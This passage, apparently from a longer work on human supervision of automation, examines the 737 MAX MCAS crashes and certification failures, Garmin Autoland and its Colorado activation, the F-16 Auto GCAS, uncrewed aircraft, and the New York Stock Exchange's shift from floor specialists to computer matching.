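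About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches, and the pilots used them to turn off the trim motor, as the directive required. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and said it wasn't working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its speed limit of 340 knots. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they are about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250, which makes the wheel much harder to turn.

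The pilots appear to have turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact, because the recorder shows two very short nose-up movements from the thumb switch. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and called its activation "unrecoverable", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. They left the NTSB's comments on the draft out of the final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including those for controlling speed. Key.Aero reported that French investigators also questioned the findings.

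The crew probably could have saved the aircraft by reducing power and trimming fully before they used the switches, but that does not make it reasonable to rely on pilots doing so. Of the three crews who faced a false reading and MCAS, only the one on the earlier Lion Air flight landed safely, and it had a third pilot to help. Three flights are too few to show how an average crew would respond, but they cast doubt on a design that needed a quick and correct response every time.

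### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In 2012 Boeing's pilots tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It kept that rating after the 2016 change, when engineers judged that the high-speed case was still the most severe and that the limit at high speed had barely changed.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it promptly. Boeing's analysis allowed them about four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House of Representatives' transportation committee criticised Boeing's assumptions about response times. The committee's investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds in the simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

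Boeing's simulations were also easier to handle than a real failure. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false angle of attack, the most obvious cause of the fault, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments it would have produced. The NTSB compared this combination with the confusing failure messages on Air France 447.

FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly, so the mistake was not Boeing's alone. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions and to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that a fault could set off.

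The "major" rating also helps explain why Boeing accepted a single vane. Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. The MAX already carried a second vane that MCAS could have used, but Boeing counted on the pilots as the backup.

### Leaving MCAS out of the manuals

In March 2016, the month Boeing expanded MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let the company remove the function from the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. That November he learned that MCAS could act at low speeds, but no one told the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted the technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

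There was also an engineering argument for not telling pilots about MCAS. They already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with using the cutout switches and would stop MCAS whether or not they knew what was moving the trim. The earlier Lion Air crew stopped it this way. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. The trim wheel also often turns by itself during an ordinary climb, because another automatic function adjusts the trim to help hold the speed, so a pilot who saw the wheel move had little reason to suspect a fault.

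The pilots of Flight 610 could not supervise MCAS. They could see the trim moving, but they could not have known which sensor was driving it or that keeping the flaps extended would stop it. Even the crew who had switched it off did not know what they had stopped, which is partly why the engineer who read their report worked on the wrong system. These pilots had never been told about MCAS, unlike the operators Bainbridge worried about, whose knowledge of a process had faded.

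The Ethiopian crash happened even though MCAS was no longer a secret and the crew used the cutout switches. To supervise an automatic function, pilots need to know that it exists, but they also need practice and enough time to act.

### Certification by Boeing on the FAA's behalf

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, and American law lets it delegate much of the work. Since 2009, an FAA-approved unit of Boeing employees has made certification decisions on the agency's behalf. Such delegation was normal practice. A 2011 government audit found that delegates had made about 90 per cent of the compliance decisions for a new design at one unnamed manufacturer.

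FAA staff are supposed to deal directly with anything critical to safety, but to do that they have to know what is critical, and the hazard rating made MCAS look less dangerous than it was. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says that the committee's Democratic majority staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA and described "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

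Foreign regulators did not catch the problem either. Indonesian officials spent ten days reviewing the MAX at Boeing's factory in April 2017. KNKT records that their briefings covered MCAS, more than a year before the pilots of Flight 610 encountered it.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

The second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing had announced the main changes to MCAS by October 2019, and the FAA approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020.

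| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Two vanes. MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | Could repeat every time the pilot stopped trimming | Once for each high reading |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilot can overcome by pulling on the column |

If the two vanes disagree, comparing them is not enough to identify which one is wrong. This matters less than it would during a landing in fog, because the pilots can fly safely without MCAS. European regulators still wanted a third source for the angle of attack, and Boeing agreed to develop one. The FAA also required a working disagreement alert on every MAX and simulator training for pilots in the new procedures. Boeing had tried to spare its customers the expense of that training.

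Congress changed the certification rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must review a design's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the approval, except for routine tasks. It must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits their managers from interfering with that work.

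Another part of the law required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots identify the most urgent problem. Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to fit the MAX fleet with the third angle-of-attack source and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

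## Systems that take control when the pilot cannot fly

Some automatic systems take control because the pilot may be unable to fly, unlike MCAS, which pushed the nose down while conscious pilots were trying to hold it up. Garmin's emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft after its pilot has stopped responding. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter out of a dive before it hits the ground and returns control to the pilot a few seconds later.

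### How emergency Autoland works

Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, won the first certification for its Autoland system in May 2020, on a single-engined turboprop, the Piper M600 SLS. British engineers had earlier used the same name for the Trident's automatic landing system.

A passenger can start Garmin's Autoland by pressing a dedicated button. The Epic E1000 AX has several of these buttons around the cabin (Ryan, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, 2026). Autoland can also start automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). On some aircraft, a loss of cabin pressure can also trigger it, since thin air can leave a pilot too confused to ask for help.

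The computer then chooses an airport within reach that has a long enough runway, and plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather. On the way, a synthetic voice tells air traffic controllers about the emergency, the aircraft's destination and its expected arrival time. The system cannot interpret their replies, so the controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way.

Autoland follows satellite guidance on the approach and does not need the radio beams of an instrument landing system. It slows the aircraft, flares, brakes on the runway and, according to aerokurier's *Mehr als 2500 Flugzeuge haben Garmin Autoland an Bord*, shuts down the engine. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* adds that the system tells the passengers how to get out.

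A pilot can cancel all this by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel, and must then fly the aircraft. This lets a healthy pilot stop an unwanted activation, but a confused pilot could also switch off needed help.

| | Automatic landing in an airliner | Emergency Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason | Fog at the destination | A pilot who can no longer fly |
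| Choice of airport | The crew choose | The computer chooses |
| Radio | The crew talk with controllers | A synthetic voice broadcasts messages |
| Guidance | Usually radio beams from the airport | Satellite navigation |
| If the system fails | A backup channel continues, or the crew take over | There may be nobody to take over |

Autoland can save lives even with a much higher failure rate than an airliner's automatic landing system, because a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed will probably die without help. An airliner in fog can divert, so its automatic landing must be about as safe as diverting.

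By the 1 per cent rule of aviation medicine, a pilot becomes incapacitated about once in a million flying hours. Suppose that every such event on a single-pilot aircraft would be fatal, and that Autoland fails in one emergency out of 20. The risk then falls from one in a million per hour to

1/1,000,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000,000 per hour.

No regulator would accept a one-in-20 failure rate for routine landings in fog, but when the pilot cannot fly, a system with that failure rate would remove 95 per cent of the danger. This calculation leaves out false alarms. A system that often took over from healthy pilots would create risks of its own, even with a cancel button.

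### The Colorado landing

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, took off from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the account of the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. When the cabin air became too thin, an emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there at about 2:20 p.m., a little over half an hour after take-off.

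On the way, the system transmitted automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated. Tower recordings captured the messages, and early news reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, repeated the claim as fact. Buffalo River then said that both pilots had remained conscious and capable. According to Aviation A2Z (2025), the company said they had "consciously elected" to leave the system in control. Its chief executive explained that they wanted to minimize uncertainty and were ready to take over if anything went wrong (БНТ Новини, *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*).

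The false message was understandable. Autoland can detect thin cabin air or a lack of pilot input, but neither shows whether the pilots are conscious. Assuming the worst makes sense if it gets controllers to clear the runway and send an ambulance, but it also makes the message a poor guide to the pilots' condition.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reprints a statement in which the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, that the emergency system had been activated, and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings by late 2026.

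The explanation of the pilots' choice therefore comes from their employer, which has an interest in showing that they acted properly. According to AIN's Matt Thurber, somebody flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, which is low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin. That fits the employer's account of the pressure failure.

### What one landing can prove

Garmin announced in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, nearly 250 of them retrofitted. Autoland is available on more than 15 models, from single-engine piston aircraft to twin-engine business jets. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency, the one in Colorado.

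That landing showed that the whole sequence could work outside a test, but it is very weak evidence of how often it would. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success therefore rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Autoland would need 29 successes in a row to demonstrate a success rate of at least 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05, and about 300 to demonstrate at least 99 per cent.

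Those landings could take decades to accumulate. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flew 200 hours a year, which is a guess, the fleet would fly 500,000 hours a year, and the 1 per cent rule would predict one incapacitated pilot every two years. The real rate could be higher, since private pilots often face looser medical standards than airline pilots. But many of the aircraft fly with a second pilot who could land instead. As with the Trident, the evidence for the system's reliability has to come mainly from testing and analysis.

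The Colorado landing also didn't test Autoland in the hardest condition, when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft. Two trained pilots were watching with oxygen masks on, and either could have cancelled the landing. There is still no recorded case of Autoland saving an aircraft in that condition.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Air Force had a different reason to automate a rescue. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics attributing 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Some of these pilots had lost their sense of which way was up, some were concentrating too hard on a target, and others had passed out in a tight turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain.

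Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and other sensors to locate the aircraft and predict its path, which it compares with a digital map of the terrain. It also allows for the height the aircraft will lose while recovering. When there is only just enough height left to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

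A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-up is about

v² / (4g) × (1 − cos θ)

where v is the speed, g is gravity and θ is the angle of the dive. The 4 is there because one of the five g only supports the aircraft's weight. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, the pull-up takes about 1,500 feet. If rolling upright takes a second and a half, the aircraft loses another 900 feet first, so the system has to act at about 2,400 feet. In a 60-degree dive it has to act at about 3,700.

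These figures are close to those from two flights over Nevada in 2020 in which F-16 pilots passed out. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that one lost consciousness at 15,800 feet and the other at 17,000. The system acted at about 2,600 feet in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have been too late without the system.

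### Why the system waits, and how pilots came to accept it

An unconscious pilot can fall more than two miles before the computer takes control, because the computer cannot easily distinguish him from a pilot who is diving on purpose. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low through valleys, and an early rescue would spoil the attack or the manoeuvre, so the computer waits until hardly any pilot would continue on purpose. In the 45-degree dive above, acting two seconds earlier would mean taking control almost 1,200 feet higher, where a competent pilot might still be about to pull up.

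Engineers call an unnecessary intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free intervention should be "timely and aggressive", meaning a last-second manoeuvre that comes close to the safety margin without crossing it. A gentler pull-up would have to start earlier, so it would interrupt more legitimate flying.

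According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the designers' aims were, in order of priority, "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last makes sense for a system that is on board for every mission but will almost never need to act. If it caused accidents or got in the way, pilots would switch it off, and then it could not save anybody.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists more detailed requirements. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The system must signal to the pilot when a recovery begins and ends. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The original MCAS would have broken several of these rules, since it acted on one faulty vane and gave pilots no indication of what was moving the trim.

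Even so, pilots resisted Auto GCAS fiercely, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The developers interviewed and surveyed them, made the system's behaviour easier to see, and revised the design repeatedly. Test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the recovery resembled what they would have done, and on training that showed the system was reliable.

Shapiro reports another cause of delay besides resistance: the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of its accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was a pilot and a physician, reviewed the data and found that the earlier study had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, and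 not because of combat or mechanical failure.

By autumn 2010 the Air Force had tested 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which is much stronger evidence than one landing. If the tests fairly represented real emergencies, we could be 95 per cent confident that the system failed less than once in about 560 recoveries. It entered service in late 2014.

### Counting the pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many when she announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an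 older count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved.

Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly secure when the pilot was unconscious and the recording shows the aircraft diving at the ground, but less so when he was awake and might have pulled up in time. The total is also plausible, given that in 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and perhaps 14 or more aircraft over the F-16's remaining service.

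Some fighters still lack Auto GCAS. Taiwan lost an F-16 at night in January 2026, after the pilot reported a computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan had upgraded its older F-16s without the system because their analogue flight controls made it difficult to install. Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot, since it depends on other equipment working. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

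Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles in supervisory control by having the machine monitor the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many collision-avoidance systems as supervisors that leave the pilot alone until safety is at risk. The pilot stays in practice by flying while the machine monitors, which suits both better than the arrangement Bainbridge criticised, in which a person monitors the machine. However, a pilot who counts on being rescued might take more risks, and one could not detect this by counting saves.

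### Aircraft with nobody on board

A pilot must take over from Auto GCAS within seconds, and Autoland only has to end the flight. A civil aircraft with no pilot on board has to complete the whole flight, including any parts that do not go to plan.

Large uncrewed civil aircraft have so far flown mostly in tests, and no airline carries passengers in one. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aircraft often used for cargo, for about 12 minutes with nobody on board. A remote pilot supervised it from about 50 miles away. In August 2024 the Chinese company Tengden first flew a twin-engined cargo aircraft designed to carry two tonnes. The flight lasted about 20 minutes.

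Passenger flights without a pilot have advanced furthest in much smaller aircraft. In October 2023, China's aviation regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no pilot's seat. It makes short, low flights along preset routes. In March 2025, the regulator allowed two companies to begin operating it commercially.

These aircraft still need staff on the ground to prepare the route, check the weather and the aircraft, monitor the flight and decide whether to delay or divert it. For flights among other traffic, a remote pilot also has to deal with air traffic controllers. This is supervisory control by radio link, and if the link fails, the supervisor cannot take the controls, so the aircraft has to continue, turn back or land by itself. It needs some of the same abilities as Autoland, but it must meet a higher standard than any landing being better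 than none, because a lost link is a foreseeable part of normal operation for an uncrewed aircraft.

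## The New York Stock Exchange: from the trading floor to the matching computer

For about 30 years, the New York Stock Exchange used computers mainly to carry orders to people, who then matched them, even though an exchange can halt trading when something fails. The people who matched the orders also owned the exchange, and they accepted computer matching only in 2006 and 2007, under outside pressure. A small trading floor still remains.

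### One order in 1970 and today

Suppose an investor in Ohio wants to buy 300 shares of a large company at the best available price.

In 1970 a brokerage telephoned or teletyped an investor's order to buy shares to its booth at the edge of the trading floor. A clerk passed it to a floor broker, who walked to the post where the company's shares traded. The specialist, the member who ran the auction in those shares, stood there, often with a crowd of other brokers. He might quote "40 to a quarter", meaning that the highest bid was $40 and the lowest offer was $40.25. The floor broker could pay $40.25 at once or ask whether anyone in the crowd would sell for an eighth of a dollar less.

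The seller might be another broker or a customer who had left a limit order, an order to trade only at a stated price or better. The specialist wrote these orders in his order book, then a paper notebook. If nobody else would sell at a reasonable price, the specialist had to sell shares from his own account. An exchange employee who overheard the trade marked it on a card, and an optical reader sent the details to the ticker. The broker then went back to the booth to have the price reported to the brokerage. Keith and Grody, in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, add that the firms on each side later sent their own records of the trade to a clearing corporation, which compared them.

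Today a program at the brokerage chooses where to send the order. It may never reach an exchange, because dealers fill many small investors' orders themselves. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* puts off-exchange trading at 41.8 per cent of the American total in the second quarter of 2020. If the order does go to an exchange, it arrives at a matching engine, a computer that holds the order book. The book might contain these offers:

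| Shares for sale | Price | Time received |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $40.02 | 10:14:50 |
| 200 | $40.01 | 10:15:02 |
| 400 | $40.01 | 10:15:07 |

The usual rule is price-time priority, under which the computer takes the lowest price first and, at the same price, the earliest order. The investor gets 200 shares from the second seller and 100 from the third, while the first seller sells nothing despite arriving first. Matching takes less time than a person needs to read the order. The New York exchange's computer makes one exception to the rule, letting floor brokers share in a trade with orders that arrived earlier at the same price.

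### Machines that carried orders

The exchange began automating with odd lots, orders for fewer than 100 shares, which its members cared little about. Odd lots did not go through the auction. Special dealers filled them at the price of the next regular trade, plus or minus an eighth of a dollar. Between 1966 and 1969 the exchange computerised the delivery of these orders, partly to free floor space by removing pneumatic tubes. The project also gave the brokerages a standard format for electronic messages.

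By then, trading had grown so fast that brokerages were struggling with the paperwork, and in 1968 the exchange closed on Wednesdays for about half the year to let them catch up. In the early 1970s the exchange tried several times to automate more of the floor's work, but each attempt failed. One system gave the specialist an electronic book, but too few orders arrived electronically to make it useful. Another, called CENTAUR, would have had brokers wear batteries on their belts to power portable terminals. Brokers could resist much smaller changes too. Keith and Grody recall that when shading was added to the order forms to help the typists, one firm's head broker stood in the middle of the floor tearing up the new forms and refused to trade until he got the old ones back.

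They argue that these systems failed because nearly everyone had to adopt them before anyone benefited. The exchange's next effort, the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), avoided this problem because one specialist could save time with it even if another ignored it. Its designers planned it in roughly an afternoon. DOT sent small orders straight from the brokerage to the specialist's post, where a printer produced each one on a card that looked like an ordinary order ticket. After trading, the specialist marked the result on the card, and the computer used a code number on the card to retrieve the rest of the details.

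DOT began operating in 1976. The SEC Historical Society reports that DOT's 1984 successor, SuperDOT, could carry orders of up to 2,000 shares. The exchange also began to replace the specialists' notebooks with electronic books, starting with the shares of the airline Pan Am. Trading volume in the October 1987 crash far exceeded the exchange's forecasts, and within 18 months every specialist had an electronic book.

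The electronic book sorted and displayed the orders, but the specialist still decided when to trade. Larry Harris, later the chief economist of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, said that specialists "still had to basically press the button". Someone also had to enter the quotes that the exchange published until early 2003, when it automated them. The exchange made this change at different times for different shares, which made the effect easier to isolate. Algorithmic trading increased, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies.

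### Why the members resisted matching

The exchange's staff could not order its members to automate. Keith and Grody point out that the members whose work a machine would change were often wealthy, ran their own businesses, and might sit on the exchange's board.

Faster delivery suited the specialists, because they could handle more orders and every order still went through them. A matching computer would have threatened the commissions they earned on limit orders, their private view of the book, and their freedom to choose when to trade. DOT took small orders away from floor brokers, but the brokers still negotiated large ones.

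The New York exchange's members accepted electronic delivery of orders but not automatic execution. A link that opened in 1978 sent orders electronically between New York and the regional exchanges, but they came out on paper for a specialist to execute. Bill Lupien, who had proposed the link on behalf of the Pacific exchange, later said that it could have executed the orders automatically, but that New York had not wanted it to.

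The members also had a serious argument that the floor saved investors money. In a market where everyone trades with dealers, each buyer and seller pays part of the dealer's profit. On the floor, customers' orders often met directly, and the specialist traded for himself in less than 20 per cent of the shares. Keith and Grody estimated that this saved investors more than $5 billion in 1986. However, a computer can also match customers without a dealer, as the economist Fischer Black had proposed in 1971, so the saving was a reason to keep the auction but not proof that a person had to run it.

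The members relied on human judgement for that. William Batten, the exchange's chairman, said in 1980 that the exchange respected the "crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions" in its technology. Black saw little need for such judgement. He reasoned that if prices already reflect what is known about a company, nobody needs to smooth their movements.

### What the floor knew

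In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) tried to find out what that judgement consisted of. They watched specialists and brokers at work in 2003, before the exchange automated its matching, and returned many times between 2008 and 2013.

The specialist's most valuable knowledge was about orders that nobody had sent yet. An investor with a million shares to sell doesn't want to put the whole order in the book, because buyers will see it and lower their bids. But somebody has to hear about the order before the investor can find a buyer. The specialist told brokers about such orders a little at a time, which people on the floor called "giving looks".

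Beunza and Millo saw a broker they call Stefano bring a large buy order to a specialist they call Ryan. Stefano described the order but did not hand it over. Ryan replied that it was "a little heavy", a hint that many others were already trying to buy and Stefano might do better to come back later. Another specialist told a broker which big firms were selling and which were interested, without giving amounts. The order book held only the prices and sizes that people had committed to.

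Specialists also controlled the pace of trading. When several brokers all wanted to sell at once, a specialist could calm them down, ask how many shares each had to sell, and look for a price at which buyers would take them all. A computer that matches orders one by one would have filled the sell orders at lower and lower bids.

The third kind of knowledge was about people. Specialists and brokers dealt with each other for years, so they remembered who had behaved badly and could refuse to help them. In earlier fieldwork on futures trading floors, Caitlin Zaloom had found that traders also listened to the tone of shouted orders, because a frightened seller meant something different from a confident one.

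The evidence from before automation comes from only about two hours of observation and three interviews in 2003, and the people interviewed had an interest in explaining why they were needed. The study describes how specialists used their knowledge but does not measure how much money that knowledge saved investors. Some of it was also easy to abuse. A specialist who knew a large buyer was coming could help the buyer find a seller or buy first for his own account.

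### Rivals, pennies and a scandal

Meanwhile, computer matching had succeeded elsewhere. Instinet, founded in 1969, let large investors trade with each other anonymously through a computer. Island, which opened in 1996, matched orders by price and time and needed no dealer to set prices. A 2005 article by Mondo Visione attributes their growth partly to 1997 SEC rules that required dealers to show customers' limit orders to the public or pass them to a system that would. By 2005, automated markets handled more than half the trading in companies listed on Nasdaq, New York's main rival.

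The New York exchange still handled about three-quarters of the trading in its listed companies. Until 2000, one of its rules had barred member firms from trading many of those shares outside an exchange. The exchanges had also agreed on a rule that discouraged trading anywhere at a worse price than New York was showing.

Decimal prices made the specialists' business less profitable. American shares traded in eighths of a dollar until 1997 and then in sixteenths, and the exchange finished moving to cents in January 2001. A dealer who bought 1,000 shares and resold them at the narrowest possible gap earned $62.50 with sixteenths but only $10 with cents. Traders could also step in front of a large order cheaply, by offering one cent more. Investors therefore had more reason to hide large orders by splitting them into small ones, which computers could send and match more cheaply than brokers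 on foot.

In December 2000 the exchange introduced Direct+, which executed small limit orders without the specialist. The exchange capped these orders at 1,099 shares and made each account wait 30 seconds between them. Direct+ still grew from 1.9 per cent of the exchange's volume in 2001 to 10.1 per cent in 2004. Specialist firms were merging as their profits shrank. There were 45 in 1990, and the seven left in 2004 lost $38 million between them.

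By then the specialists had also lost much of their reputation. Their rules required them to let customers' orders trade with each other whenever possible. If one customer would sell at $20.00 and another would buy at $20.05, the specialist was supposed to pair them, but he could instead buy from the first, sell to the second and keep five cents a share. Investigators found that specialists at five firms had traded ahead of customers in ways like this between 1999 and 2003. The firms paid more than $240 million in a 2004 settlement.

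The SEC also accused specialists of freezing the electronic book. Specialists told Beunza and Millo that they did this because they could not run an auction among the brokers in front of them while the computer kept changing the price. Their explanation is plausible, and a judge later overturned the conviction of leading specialists. But the explanation covers only the freezing and does not justify trading ahead of customers.

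### The rule that protected only automatic quotes

A trade-through is a trade at a worse price than another market is displaying. Suppose shares are offered at $20.00 in New York and at $20.02 on an electronic market. Under the exchanges' old agreement, a buyer was supposed to try New York first. But a specialist could take up to 30 seconds to respond, and by then both offers might be gone.

The SEC approved Regulation NMS by three votes to two on 6 April 2005. The regulation banned most trade-throughs in all the main American shares, but it protected a price only if a computer could trade against it immediately. If the $20.00 offer needed a specialist's approval, other markets could ignore it.

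Beunza and Millo describe this as the government forcing the exchange to automate. Strictly speaking, the exchange could have kept quoting by hand, but it would have lost the protection that had helped bring it orders. The exchange also helped shape the final rule. In April 2004 its new chief executive, John Thain, promised the SEC to make New York a "fast market". The SEC then dropped its plan to classify whole markets as fast or slow and instead distinguished between automatic and manual quotes, which allowed the exchange to keep a floor.

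Members were also losing their power to refuse automation. In March 2006 the exchange merged with Archipelago, an electronic rival, and became a company owned by shareholders, so specialists no longer had a vote on the matter just because they traded there.

### The Hybrid Market

The Hybrid Market came into use between October 2006 and early 2007. It removed the size limit on automatic execution but kept the specialists to run auctions alongside the computer. If a price moved too far too fast, automatic trading in that share paused and the specialist took over. The exchange also kept people in charge of the auctions that open and close the trading day.

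Junius Peake, a finance professor who wanted a single electronic order book, had compared the plan to strapping a jet engine onto a Sopwith Camel, a First World War biplane. The computer and the specialists' auctions did turn out to be badly matched. While a specialist was gathering bids for an auction, the computer would trade with the order he had in mind. The exchange's computers were also slow, taking about 360 milliseconds to process an order when competitors took ten or less.

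| Year | Exchange's share of trading in its listed companies | Specialists' and floor brokers' share of the exchange's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80% | 48% |
| 2003 | 78% | 37% |
| 2005 | 76% | 29% |
| 2006 | 71% | 19% |
| 2007 | 44% | 11% (January to June) |
| 2009 | 27% | 22% |
| 2012 | 24% | Not given |

News reports commonly put the number of people on the floor at around 5,000 at the turn of the century and around 500 by 2020, though they may not all have counted the same groups. By early 2008, three of the five trading rooms had closed. One specialist firm returned its licence because it thought nobody would buy it. Goldman Sachs paid $5.4 billion for all of the specialist firm Spear, Leeds & Kellogg in 2000. It later put only the floor trading unit up for sale, at $30 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014).

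The exchange lost market share for reasons besides Hybrid. Regulation NMS took effect in the same year, and new electronic exchanges such as BATS, partly owned by the big Wall Street banks, were charging low fees and paying some traders for their orders. Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton reported in 2011 that Hybrid had cut the time needed to execute an order from about ten seconds to less than one and had made prices more accurate. They also found that it widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which made immediate trading more expensive.

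In November 2008 the exchange tried again, with a system that former and current floor traders had helped design. Specialists became "designated market makers". They gave up their early look at incoming orders and traded through their own algorithms during the day. They ran auctions by hand only at the open, at the close and when trading was disrupted. The exchange made heavy use of this switch to manual auctions on 6 May 2010.

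By the exchange's figures, the new market makers' share of trading more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, to 13 per cent. The table shows the same recovery, but the later figures include the market makers' algorithms, so they don't mean that trading by hand had returned. When Beunza and Millo visited one of the posts in 2009, the market maker was watching six screens, and no broker came by for an hour. Floor brokers could message each other on handheld computers, but they had mostly stopped exchanging hints with the market maker. As a result, people on the floor no longer shared much of the information they used to exchange during the day.

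The opening and closing auctions gave the market makers some of the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended for people who supervise machines. Beunza and Millo doubted that a few minutes a day would be enough to train a new generation.

### The floor closes in 2020

On 23 March 2020 the exchange shut its trading floor because of Covid-19, while electronic trading continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) dates the reopening to 26 May. For two months, researchers could see how the same market worked without people on the floor.

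Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared shares listed in New York with similar shares elsewhere, before and after the trading floor closed. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to separate the effect of the closure from the turmoil of the pandemic. If an index of pricing errors (temporary departures from a share's estimated value) rose from 10 to 15 on Nasdaq and from 10 to 15.5 in New York, the shared rise of 5 would count as the effect of the pandemic and the extra 0.5 as that of the closure.

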